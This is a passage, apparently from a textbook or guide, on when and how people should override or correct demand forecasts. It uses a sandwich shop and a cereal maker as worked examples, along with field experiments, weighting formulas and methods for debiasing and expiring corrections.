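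A correction's effect on profit is harder to measure than its effect on accuracy. A company can calculate the error of every forecast as soon as the sales figures arrive, but it can't observe the profit it would have made with a different order. Zalando blocked overrides at random across about five million combinations of product and country, and couldn't tell whether the poorly rated half of the overrides had lost money. A sandwich shop can't run such an experiment, but its manager can work out what each of her corrections changed in the bread order, and skip the ones that would have changed nothing.

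## Choosing where people should intervene

The sandwich shop's manager could use what she knows about the road closure at several points. She could ask the software's designers to add a column for closures, or enter this closure as an input and let the model make the forecast. She could switch to another formula, change the software's forecast of 200, or have the software average her forecast with its own. If she has no idea how many customers will still come, she could delay the bread order until she finds out more. These options take very different amounts of her time and go wrong in different ways.

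| Where people act | Knowledge it lets in | Time it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the model only | What usually drives sales | Weeks per model, none per forecast | Nobody is watching in an unusual week |
| Supplying inputs | Known events, such as a closure | Minutes per event | The estimated effect is wrong, or nobody deletes a cancelled event |
| Choosing among models | Whether the old patterns still hold | Minutes or hours per group of products | All the models lack the same fact |
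| Correcting flagged forecasts | Facts about the flagged cases | Minutes per flag | The rule flags the wrong cases |
| Approving every forecast | Anything the reviewer knows | Minutes per forecast | Time runs out, or reviewers make needless changes |
| Averaging by formula | The person's whole forecast, diluted | A separate human forecast each time | A decisive fact gets the same small weight as a hunch |
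| Halting the action | A doubt, without a better number | Minutes per case | Doing nothing costs more than the bad forecast |

### Acting before the software makes a forecast

"Designing the model only" means that people don't intervene after they have designed the model. This suits products for which forecasting errors do little harm. Designers can account for office closures on bank holidays, but not for events they can't foresee.

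Lokad, a software company that wants firms to judge forecasts by money alone, argues that planners should keep improving the design of the forecasting software instead of correcting individual forecasts. A correction to next week's forecast is worthless a week later, while a change to the software may last. When a ship blocks a port, one new line of code can replace thousands of corrections, and Lokad wants systems that a specialist can change within an hour. It estimates that about one in ten of these changes is a lasting improvement, but it sells this kind of system and offers no data. Changing the software can save a lot of time. In a store with 3,000 products, correcting every forecast for a road closure would take 100 hours at two minutes each, while entering the closure once would take minutes. But a mistake in that entry or line of code would also affect all 3,000 forecasts, and an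 hour leaves little time for testing.

Two experiments in the spare-parts trade suggest that profit depends on where people intervene. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment, described earlier, merchants' overrides of a tool's decisions cut profitability by 5.77%. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment in which merchants could instead change the demand forecast that goes into an inventory algorithm. Profitability rose by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. A merchant who changes the forecast leaves the algorithm to work out how much stock to hold, whereas one who overrides the stock decision has to judge both demand and stock. This probably accounts for some of the difference, though the experiments may have differed in other ways. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021)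 suggests going further by having buyers choose which products to carry, using what they know about each product's prospects, while the algorithm divides the stock among the stores.

A person can also choose which model to use instead of adjusting its forecast, as hurricane forecasters do when they weigh several models' storm tracks. If the road closes for good, the manager could switch from the shop's formula to one that copies last week's sales. She only needs to know that sales won't return to their old level. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), a patent application that reprints an academic study, cites research in which people's choice of model captured trends and seasons better than an automatic procedure did. But switching can't add information that all the models lack, so both of the shop's formulas still forecast 200 for the first week of the closure.

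### The time budget

Suppose a retailer makes 26,000 forecasts a week and a planner needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all takes about 867 hours, but four planners working 40 hours each have only 160 hours. To check every forecast, the retailer could hire 18 more planners or allow 22 seconds per forecast, which is barely enough time to read the product's name and look at a graph.

Organizations usually review by exception, which means people check only the forecasts that a rule has flagged. If the rule flags 8% of forecasts, the planners check 2,080 in about 69 hours. That leaves them 91 hours to find out, for example, which roads are about to close. They need that time because a planner can notice something odd in a two-minute check but can seldom explain it. If every check included a phone call and took 15 minutes, the four planners could check only 640 forecasts, or 2.5% of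 the total.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) points out that when forecasts are frequent and numerous, people have less time to adjust each one and gain less by doing so. It recommends much more human review for strategic forecasts, such as those Google uses to plan data-centre capacity years ahead, because there are few of them and mistakes are expensive. *Utilizing People, Analytics, and AI for Decision Making* (Brau, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 retail supply-chain executives, which found that managers' judgment played a larger part the further a company was from the final customer. This may be because such companies need fewer forecasts. A factory may need one where the shops it supplies need thousands. The interviews do not show whether managers' judgment makes the forecasts better.

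### When a forecast is worth a look

Let *p* be the chance that a forecast contains a serious error, *L* the loss that a review would avoid if it does, and *c* the cost of looking. Over many similar forecasts, each review saves *p* × *L* on average, so it pays to look when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a planner costs £30 an hour, a two-minute review costs £1. If a serious error would lose £50 and a review always prevents it, the review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 2%. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, *L* falls to £25 and the threshold rises to 4%. If they also needlessly change one good forecast in ten, at an average cost of £5, each review costs nearly 50p more and the threshold rises to about 6%.

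Following the rule often means passing over the strangest-looking numbers, which planners instinctively check first. A forecast for a jar of spice may have a 30% chance of being badly wrong, but if the error would lose only £3, a review saves 90p on average and costs £1. Reviewing an ordinary-looking forecast for a big promotion, with a 5% chance of losing £400, saves £20 on average. If more forecasts pass the test than the planners can check, they should start with the highest *p* × *L*. Each review then costs more than the £1 in wages, because it takes time from another worthwhile forecast.

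A company can estimate *p* without reviewing any forecasts, by counting how often those with a given flag turned out badly wrong once actual sales were known. *L* is harder to estimate because it depends on what reviewers would have done. The cleanest way is to send reviewers a random selection of the flagged forecasts and compare the results with those for the rest.

Flags based on past errors are quick to check. The alarm rule described earlier might raise about 100 alarms a week across 26,000 series, and checking them takes less than four hours. But these flags arrive only after the first bad orders, so the company also needs flags for events. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (2026), McKinley, Brau and colleagues advise planners to step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a competitor's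 shortage. Planners can then start from the news and look for the forecasts it affects, which is much quicker than trying to think of news for each forecast.

### Averaging by formula

Instead of deciding case by case who is right, a company can collect a human forecast for every product and average it with the model's. Let *M* be the variance of the model's errors, *H* the variance of the person's errors, and *C* their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to miss in the same direction. If the person's forecast gets weight *w* and the model's gets 1 − *w*, and both errors average zero, the variance of the combined error is

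*w*²*H* + (1 − *w*)²*M* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight on the person:

*w* = (*M* − *C*) / (*M* + *H* − 2*C*)

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the person's 15, so *M* = 100 and *H* = 225. With a correlation of 0.3, *C* is 0.3 × 10 × 15 = 45 and the best weight is 55 / 235, or 0.23. The table shows how the best weight changes with the correlation.

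| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Standard deviation of combined error | Same, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 | 11.9 |

When the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a forecaster who is clearly worse than the model still reduces its error by about 7% if the two forecasts are given the best weights. A simple half-and-half average would make the error slightly larger. Above a correlation of 0.67, the best weight for the person's forecast is negative, which means moving the model's forecast away from the person's. In theory this still helps a little, but it depends on knowing the correlation precisely, so a sensible company would set the weight to zero and use the model's forecast alone.

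High correlations are common because both errors include the part of demand that nobody could have predicted. If unpredictable demand has a standard deviation of 8 and the two forecasters' remaining errors are unrelated, *C* is 64. The correlation is then 0.43, and the best weight on the person's forecast falls to 0.18.

A fixed weight works worst when conditions change. In the week of the closure the software forecasts 200 and the manager 120, and a weight of 0.23 on her forecast combines these into about 182. The shop sells 100. The formula gives her forecast its usual weight even though she knows about the notice, because that weight was estimated from weeks when she had no such knowledge. If the road then stays closed and the model keeps forecasting 60 too high, its mean squared error rises from 100 to 3,700. With that figure for *M*, and if the manager's errors still average zero, the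 best weight on her forecast is about 0.95. A company that averages its forecasts therefore needs a way to raise the weight on the person's forecast quickly after conditions change, but a week or two of new errors gives it little evidence for choosing the new weight.

### Weights on unfamiliar topics

Someone who asks an AI model about a new subject has no past errors to help her decide how much weight to give its forecasts. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what she can safely do. In their mathematical model, she knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. If she knew that too, she could benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts.

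Without it, she can be certain of an improvement if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are uncorrelated with hers or tend to go the opposite way. If they tend to go the same way, she can be certain only when

*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise)

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If *δ* is 50 and a fifth of her variance is noise, *γ* has to stay below 10. If she is a poor forecaster and three-fifths is noise, it can go up to 30. Good forecasters therefore have the most trouble finding a safe way to use the AI.

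Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events for which they had 7,383 human forecasts. It was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social-science survey experiments. With the standard deviations of 10 and 15 used above, a correlation of 0.22 gives the person's forecast a weight of 0.26. Using the same weight where the correlation is 0.96 would produce a combined standard deviation of 11.2, which is worse than the model's 10 alone.

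The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike people and models are. On a yes-or-no question, two forecasters who both say 50% always miss by the same amount in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. The raw forecasts from both people and models also scored worse on ForecastBench than answering 50% to every question would have, which suggests the sample was unusual. Still, a weight estimated on one kind of question may be badly wrong for another.

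Asking the model to reason like a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and, for the survey experiments, −0.34. None of the instructions made the correlation negative in any other case. Even for the survey experiments, adding the model's forecasts reduced the squared error of well-calibrated human forecasts by only about 6%.

### A field experiment with three degrees of involvement

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested how much human involvement in forecasting is best at a multinational consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The company's forecasting process had six steps, from converting the retailer's data to releasing the final forecast. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. The software handled 873 products alone.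 For 746, people could intervene in two steps: setting the retailer's share of demand, and weighing the company's own forecast against the retailer's. For the other 269, people took part in all six steps. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and didn't know about the different arrangements.

The researchers analysed only the last week. They classed demand for a product as uncertain if the product had been on sale for less than six months. The table gives the estimated average error under each arrangement as a percentage of actual demand, adjusted for differences between the products.

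| Products and horizon | Software alone | People in two steps | People in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For established products, full human involvement halved the error 13 weeks ahead, but involving people in just two steps worked best two weeks ahead. For new products, full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons. Revilla and colleagues suggest that over short horizons people mistake noise for a signal and make needless adjustments, while over long ones they rely more on a product's long-run average and on what they know about how such products sell.

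Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most, but one week is weak support for a general rule. The week was in April 2020, early in the pandemic, when even a shampoo that had been on sale for years may have had unusual sales. "Low uncertainty" here refers to the product's age, not the state of the market. The figures for new products with full involvement also rest on few cases. New products made up 27% of the sample, so that group probably had about 70 of them, and the 199% has a standard error of 50 points. The 13-week measure is also described unclearly. In places it seems to be the forecast divided by actual demand, which would make 100% the ideal, though the established products would still rank in the same order.

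### Why a car-parts retailer found the opposite

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* summarises a study of an American car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, although a typical store has room for only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can override it. Their discretion improved decisions most where data were scarce, as with new parts, or where demand was volatile.

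In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision 53% of the time, failed to step in when they could have helped 10% of the time, and overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have 38% of the time. On these figures, only about one override in five was right. If the model was right whenever managers should have left it alone, never overriding it would have been the right decision about 80% of the time.

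The managers did override more often where their judgment was more useful, but only slightly. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a rate of 48% to about 50%. FM magazine says that managers chose effectively when to override, which seems generous. Their overrides for new parts may well have been valuable, and the company may well still have gained by stopping most of the others.

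Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found that people harmed forecasts for new products and the other found that they helped. The retailer's managers only had to say whether a part belonged in a store. Someone who knows that a new brake pad fits a popular car can answer that without predicting whether the store will sell 14 or 40. The consumer-goods forecasters had to predict the quantity, and those involved in all six steps could introduce an error at each one. The forecasters also worked on randomly assigned products, while the managers chose their own cases.

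The information people have may matter even more. According to AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy bodies behind the research, the value of intervention at the retailer depended greatly on whether analysts could get varied information that the model couldn't capture. The consumer-goods company's forecasters had less to add because its model already received scheduled promotions and the online retailer's own demand signals.

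A third case comes from Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), who in *Predictably Unpredictable?* studied Canyon Bicycles, a bicycle maker that renews its range every season and so has to forecast sales of products with no sales history. A machine-learning model that drew on comparable older products had an error 24% lower than the experts' forecasts. Adding those forecasts to the model cut the error by a further 14%. The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the model's but still improved them, as the formula for averaging predicts when errors don't overlap too much. The age of a product is therefore a poor guide to whether a person should intervene. It is better to ask what information the person has about the product that the model lacks, and to use a formula to weight their forecast.

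The car-parts study also found that overrides depend on who can put pressure on the person making them. Managers removed a recommended part in 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores and 37% of those for independent stores. The managers said independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Removing the parts for independent stores made decisions worse, because many of them would have sold.

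### Asking for facts instead of numbers

In one survey of more than 240 firms, about 84% combined human judgment with models. About 45% let people adjust the model's output, 24% averaged the human and model forecasts with equal weight, and 15% corrected human forecasts for past bias. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compares these methods with alternatives that few companies use.

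Two of the alternatives learn from past corrections. Suppose the sandwich shop's manager cut the forecast by 40, 60 and 80 for three road closures, and sales fell by 50, 75 and 100. She now suggests a cut of 80 for the next closure. "Integrative judgment learning" rescales her number. Each of her past cuts was a fifth too small, so it multiplies the 80 by 1.25 and takes off 100. "Human-guided learning" uses only the fact that she expects a closure, not the size of her cut. It takes off 75, the average effect of the past three closures.

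In the laboratory, 353 American students forecast a series that rose steadily, with little noise and occasional jumps in demand. Before each jump, a message warned them and gave the range of its likely size. The score below is the average error in periods with jumps, divided by the typical change between periods in the training data.

| Method | What the person supplies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for past bias | A forecast made without seeing the model's | 0.56 |
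| Model input | The event's effect, without seeing the baseline | 0.49 |
| Equal average | A forecast made without seeing the model's | 0.43 |
| Ordinary adjustment | A change to the baseline on screen | 0.38 |
| Integrative judgment learning | The event's effect, which software rescales | 0.31 |
| Human-guided learning | The fact that an event is coming | 0.31 |

Brau and colleagues expected model input to beat ordinary adjustment, but it did worse. Having people supply an input instead of adjusting the output isn't enough if the software uses their number unchanged. In a noisier version of the task with 95 students, both learning methods again beat ordinary adjustment, and rescaling the person's number worked better than ignoring it.

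The field study used 73,121 product-store combinations at a large retailer between February and September 2020. The retailer's machine-learning system had an average percentage error of 60.1%, and planners' corrections raised it to 60.8%. When the researchers applied the two learning methods to the same corrections, the error fell to 58.6% and 58.2%. So the planners apparently had useful information but lost it when they turned it into a number. Asking only for the event was significantly better for discounts and for phantom inventory (stock that exists in the records but not on the shelf). These were the two most common reasons for a correction, so the software had plenty of examples to learn from.

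Some of this gain may not come from people's corrections. Both methods also re-estimate how much to trust the system's forecast, which would correct any consistent bias in it, and the field study had no comparison that did this without human input. The researchers also calculated the results afterwards from planners' ordinary corrections, and planners who could only tick a box might be less careful. Neither method has past cases to learn from when an event is the first of its kind, so the manager has to rely on her own estimate.

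*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes a method designed around what planners do well. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and judging the size of cuts, but poor at judging the size of increases. The method was about as accurate as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it took 38% less time than ordinary judgmental forecasting. A saving of that size would reduce the 867 hours to about 540, still far more than four planners have, so the company would need to flag forecasts as well.

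### Adding a supervisor

Some companies have a second person check the first person's work. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments on one such arrangement. An AI system makes a forecast, a planner accepts or revises it, and a supervisor chooses which version to use.

A supervisor choosing between an original forecast and a revised one needs to know how often such revisions help. If half of all revisions improve the forecast, that figure gives no reason to prefer either version. If large cuts help 70% of the time and large increases only 35%, the supervisor can accept the large cuts and reject the large increases. In the first experiment, participants saw only an overall chance of improvement, and their choices showed overoptimism and anchoring on the average. In the second, participants saw separate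 chances by the direction and size of the revision. Widening the gaps between those chances had no significant effect when the level of detail stayed the same. When the gaps were large, however, more detail led participants to use the guidance more.

People can use the guidance more without choosing better forecasts, and software could follow it as well as any supervisor. The company could block large increases unless the planner gives a reason. A supervisor is worth paying for if she knows something that the planner doesn't and that isn't in the record, or if she can ask the planner what the revision is based on.

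### Halting the action

Sometimes a person can see that a forecast or decision is wrong without knowing what would be right. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes pricing algorithms that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small sellers. A rule that held any price below cost until someone reviewed it would have stopped the one-penny sales without a demand forecast, and it would have taken none of the reviewer's time in normal weeks.

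Holding a price for an hour does little harm, but many actions can't be paused safely. Suppose again that an unsold sandwich costs the shop £1 and a missed sale loses it £3. If the manager follows the forecast of 200 during the closure and 100 customers come, she wastes £100. If she distrusts the forecast and cancels the bread, she loses £300. Before she relies on being able to stop the order, she needs to agree on a fallback with the baker, such as bread for 60 sandwiches on Monday and the rest once she has seen the first lunchtime's sales.

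## Making a correction and withdrawing it in time

A planner who has good grounds for changing a forecast still has to choose the right size for the change and remove it on the right day. The work goes in this order:

1. Check that the baseline doesn't already include the event.
2. Write down the reason for the correction and the evidence for it.
3. Estimate its size from similar past events.
4. Set the dates on which it starts and ends.
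5. Save the baseline next to the corrected forecast.
6. When the sales figures arrive, compare both forecasts with them.

A cereal maker is planning a one-week promotion, and its software forecasts sales of 600 boxes for that week. Three past promotions raised sales by 10%, 25% and 40%, an average of 25%, which suggests a corrected forecast of 600 × 1.25 = 750 boxes. The sales team expects a 60% increase, to 960 boxes. At the three British manufacturers that Fildes and colleagues studied, the median upward correction was 20% and the mean was 57.5%, so a 60% correction would be large but not unheard of.

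### Counting an event twice

If the software's inputs include the promotion, the 600 may already reflect its effect. Ordinary sales might be 480, which the software has raised by 25% to 600. A planner who adds another 25% would then forecast 750, which is 150 too high. The planner can usually check this against the forecasts for the weeks before and after, which would be close to 480 if the 600 includes the promotion. Planners at the European grocer described earlier often counted discounts twice in this way.

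Forecasting software that has no information about promotions can still include part of their effect in its forecasts. Say ordinary sales are 600, and a promotion has added 150 in one week out of five. The average over all weeks is then 630. A planner who adds 25% to that for a promotion gets about 788 instead of 750, and the forecast for every ordinary week is 30 too high. De Baets (2016) explains in *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* that a forecast made from such raw data needs a correction in every period, upward for promotions and downward otherwise. If the software first removes the effects of past promotions, planners can leave the forecasts for ordinary weeks unchanged.

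The average from past events can hide the same problem. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal give the example of a campaign fronted by a celebrity in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. If celebrities also fronted the earlier campaigns, the 25% average already includes their effect, and adding 10 points for this one would count it twice.

Writing down the reason makes these mistakes easier to spot. According to the OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments*, having to document and justify a correction also discourages unnecessary ones. Unlike "strong promotion", a note such as "20% off from 3 to 9 March, confirmed by the retailer" gives a colleague something to check and shows when the reason will lapse.

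### Estimating the size from past events

The increases from the three promotions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Once we include the uncertainty in an average of only three numbers, the next increase would typically differ from 25% by about 17 points, or 104 boxes. The difference between entering 750 and 770 is therefore too small to justify a long meeting. Three different numbers in random order rise steadily one time in six, so even if the increases happened in the order given, they are weak evidence of a trend that would put the next one at 55%.

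*Structured analogies for forecasting* proposes a stricter way to use past cases. Experts list similar cases, rate how similar each one is to the present case, and match each past outcome to the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator then derives the forecast. When experts predicted the decisions made in eight conflicts, 46% of their forecasts with this method were accurate, compared with 32% of their unaided forecasts, which was little better than chance.

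Choosing between decisions is a different task from estimating sales, but the division of labour looks worth copying. If the planner rates the similarity of past promotions before seeing how well they sold, she can't choose ratings that produce the number she already had in mind. If she rates the 40% promotion as twice as similar as each of the others, the weighted average is (10 + 25 + 2 × 40) / 4, or about 29%, and the forecast is about 770. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal cite a laboratory study in which software that found similar promotions and supplied their average effect made forecasts more accurate.

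In the journal Foresight, Nigel Harvey, a psychologist who studies forecasting, recommends breaking the estimate into parts and asking more than one person how large the correction should be. For example, if the earlier promotions ran in 40 shops of similar size and the new one will run in only 20, the expected increase in total sales falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the forecast becomes 675.

### Debiasing the sales team's estimate

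Debiasing means removing a consistent error from someone's estimates before using them. Suppose the sales team predicted increases of 20%, 50% and 80% before the three past promotions, and sales rose by 10%, 25% and 40%. Each increase was half what the team predicted. Halving its new prediction of 60% gives 30%, so the corrected forecast is 600 × 1.3 = 780.

A forecast of 780 is better than 750 if the team can tell good promotions from bad ones. On this record it can, because it made its highest claim before the largest increase. If it had predicted 60% every time, the same results would show that its claims were too high and didn't help predict which promotion would do best. The planner should then ignore the claim and use the average increase of 25%.

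The textbook chapter *Human judgment* describes a general version called Theil's correction method. Applied to promotions, it fits a line to past claims and results:

actual increase = *c* + *d* × claimed increase

The planner then puts each new claim into the fitted formula. For the cereal maker, *c* is 0 and *d* is 0.5. For a team whose claims are always 10 points too high, *c* is −10 and *d* is 1, so a claim of 60% becomes 50%. A real record would not fit a line perfectly, and with only three cases the estimates of *c* and *d* would be very rough.

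The chapter reports some evidence that the method improves judgmental forecasts, but warns that people may try to get around it. A sales team that learns of the halving can claim 120%. Biases also change. If a new sales director starts making realistic claims, halving turns a correct 30% into 15%. *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) points out that the method can reduce accuracy when conditions change, because it corrects biases that no longer apply, and suggests giving recent forecasts more weight.

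Some biases do last long enough to correct. Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee, whose members come from government and industry, adjusts statistical forecasts by consensus in two rounds. A 2008 analysis found that its published domestic tourism forecasts were too optimistic, especially for the long run, and data up to 2011 showed the same bias. OTexts raises the possibility that the committee had confused forecasts with targets.

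### Information that draws people off the average

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal tested how well people use a known average when they also have other information. In their first experiment, they analysed the forecasts of 112 management students in Britain and Turkey, who each predicted the sales of 12 products during a promotion. The students were told that past promotions had raised sales by 50% on average. The screen showed 24 periods of sales, including one earlier promotion, and a baseline that excluded promotion effects. It also showed up to four written reasons why the new promotion might do better or worse than usual, such as a doubled budget or a celebrity who had pulled out.

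The reasons had no effect on the simulated sales, so the best estimate was always about 50%. The students' median estimate was 30%, and only a quarter of their estimates were above 50%. They seem to have chosen numbers between the baseline and the sales in the last promotion, which produces forecasts that are too low on average. Their forecasts were also about 10% lower when they saw four negative reasons than when they saw four positive ones. Even when they saw equal numbers of good and bad reasons, their estimates were further from the average than when they saw none.

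One more promotion should barely change an average of many. If the 50% is the average of 20 promotions and the next one raises sales by 80%, the new average is 51.4%. According to Fildes and colleagues, forecasters in practice nevertheless usually copy the last promotion's increase. Their fitted model implies that the students' forecasts were about 8% higher if the last promotion had raised sales by 70% than if it had raised them by 30%.

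The second experiment involved 30 executives taking a forecasting course. Some saw a past promotion but no reasons, and the rest saw reasons but no past promotion. Both kinds of information shifted their estimates. Among those who saw a past promotion, estimates differed by about 20% depending on whether the last increase was 70% or 30%, more than twice the effect on the students. The executives' mean estimate was 49% and their median 40%, so they were less prone to guess too low.

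The experiments were designed so that the written reasons had no predictive value, whereas doubling a real promotion's budget may well raise sales. Fildes and colleagues reply that companies usually have no evidence of how much such things matter, though they note the effect of weather on beer sales as an exception. Some participants may also have thought that typing 50% twelve times wasn't what the researchers wanted. The results are good evidence that people respond to reasons without knowing their predictive value, but weak evidence of how much accuracy companies lose as a result. The cereal maker's planner would do well to start from 25% and change it only for a reason whose past effect somebody has measured.

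### Corrections in ordinary periods

De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, studied what kind of software forecast helps people most when promotions occasionally disturb sales. In the first experiment, 153 students looked at graphs of sales over 50 past periods, 5 or 20 of which had promotions. They then forecast sales for the next two periods, one with a promotion and one without. One group had no software forecast, another had a forecast made from the raw sales, and a third had a forecast made from sales with the promotion effects removed.

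Because the sales were simulated, the researchers could compare each forecast with the ideal one, which included everything but the random noise. The average gap was 33 units without software and 29 with either type of software forecast. In all three groups, forecasts were on average about 8 units too low for promotions and about 14 too high for ordinary periods. The software helped by making people's forecasts less scattered, but it did not reduce these biases.

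The thesis by De Baets also reports how far the software's own forecasts were from the ideal. For the group whose software had removed the promotion effects, the average gaps were:

| Period | Software alone | After people's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| With a promotion | 77 | 31 |
| Without a promotion | 6 | 27 |

Corrections cut the error by more than half in promotion periods but more than quadrupled it in ordinary periods. People who corrected only the promotion periods would have achieved the same reduction without increasing the error in ordinary periods.

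In the second experiment, another 50 students received forecasts that already included the effect of the coming promotion, so nobody needed to change them. The biases almost disappeared and the average gap fell to 23. The scatter fell by only about a fifth, because participants kept changing the forecasts. They entered their forecasts by clicking on a graph, which may account for a little of the scatter.

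De Baets and Harvey conclude that building promotion effects into a forecast is worthwhile, but removing them from past data may not be worth the effort. Leaving them in is risky for a company that adds a fixed percentage to its baseline for promotions. If ordinary sales are 600 but the software calculates a baseline of 630 from the raw data, the company will count part of the promotion effect twice each time it forecasts a promotion.

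### What happens after the end date

Planning software can remove a correction automatically. Iptor's *Working with sales promotion adjustments* describes how the planner attaches the correction to a specified period and the system checks whether a promotion is active when it calculates the forecast. But the normal forecast may be too high for the week after a cereal promotion, since customers who bought extra still have some left.

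*Forecast adjustments during post-promotional periods* (Hewage, Perera and De Baets, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people without guidance treated the period after a promotion as a normal one. Telling them that sales often dip made their forecasts more accurate, and giving them the average size of the dip helped more. If past promotions were followed by a 10% dip, the cereal maker needs a second correction, from 600 to 540, with its own end date.

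The promotion can also distort the baseline. If the software uses exponential smoothing with *a* = 0.2 and treats promotional sales of 750 as normal, its next forecast is 0.2 × 750 + 0.8 × 600 = 630. When sales dip to 540, that forecast is 90 too high. If the promotion week is marked as exceptional, the software skips it and the baseline stays at 600.

Once the results are in, the planner can score every proposed forecast. Suppose the promotion sells 720 boxes and stock doesn't run out. The baseline missed by 120 boxes, the average of past promotions by 30, the debiased claim by 60 and the sales team's original claim by 240. The planner then adds the actual increase of 20% to the record. This lowers the average of past promotions from 25% to about 24%, and the share of the sales team's claims that comes true from 50% to 45%. Fildes and Goodwin recommend examining the reasons for large errors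 as part of a programme to improve forecasts, without an atmosphere of blame. Blame would presumably make people less willing to record their reasons honestly.

### A correction that the model catches up with

It's harder to know when to withdraw a correction for a lasting drop in demand than one for a promotion, which has an obvious end date. Suppose demand falls from 100 to 60 and stays there. A planner hears about it in advance and subtracts 40 from the forecast, which is right at first. But smoothing software with *a* = 0.2 closes a fifth of the remaining gap with each new sales figure, so the correction needed after *n* observations is only 40 × 0.8ⁿ.

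| Observations since the drop | Baseline | Correction needed | Forecast if the planner still subtracts 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 92 | 32 | 52 |
| 2 | 86 | 26 | 46 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 73 | 13 | 33 |
| 10 | 64 | 4 | 24 |

After five observations, the corrected forecast is about 33, while demand is 60. From the fourth observation on, the company would do better with no correction. Someone who saw only the corrected forecasts might conclude that demand was recovering, because sales keep exceeding them. They would need the saved baseline to see the real cause.

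The planner could shrink the correction by a fifth after each observation, but she would need to know the value of *a*, which some software re-estimates. It is easier to enter the expected level of 60 and let the system calculate the difference from the current baseline. The 60 also needs a review date, because demand may change again.

Some models don't adjust to a change on their own. The sandwich shop's formula stays 60 too high after the first week of a permanent road closure, so the manager has to subtract 60 every week until somebody fixes the formula. If her correction expired automatically before then, the error would return. She has to remove the correction on the day of the fix, or the forecast will drop from 100 to 40.

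### When to change the model instead

A correction for a temporary event should end when the event does, and the event should usually not change the software's estimate of normal demand. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar list several ways to handle an interruption such as the COVID-19 pandemic within the model. Forecasters can mark the affected periods as missing, give them less weight, or add a term that estimates the interruption's effect. Marking periods as missing does serious harm if the change turns out to be lasting. If the planner does this for the weeks when demand was 60, the software has no data showing the fall and continues to forecast 100.

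After a lasting break, changing the model is better than correcting its output every week. In a smoothing model, this can be as simple as replacing the stored forecast of 100 with 60. The next forecast is then 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 60 = 60, and nobody has to remember to withdraw a correction.

But a change to the model is harder to undo. If demand returns to 100 after two observations, a planner who corrected only the output can delete the correction and fall back on a baseline of 86. If she had instead reset the model to 60, its forecast would be 40 too low and would catch up only slowly unless someone reset it again. When the council announces that a road will close permanently, the shop should change its model at once. If a water main bursts and nobody knows when the road will reopen, a weekly correction with an expiry date is safer.

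Recurring events also belong in the model, even though each one is temporary. Lancaster University's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions* describes a fully automated promotion model that was substantially more accurate than both the baseline and the experts' forecasts, though experts could still improve on it under some conditions. But with only three past promotions to learn from, such a model could hardly improve on the cereal planner's 25%.

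## Why overseers intervene too much or too little

A person overseeing forecasts can change ones that were fine or approve ones that were badly wrong. Most of the recorded mistakes are needless changes, as at the American car-parts retailer described earlier. But most of these records come from ordinary periods, when there are few bad forecasts to miss.

### Losing confidence after seeing a model err

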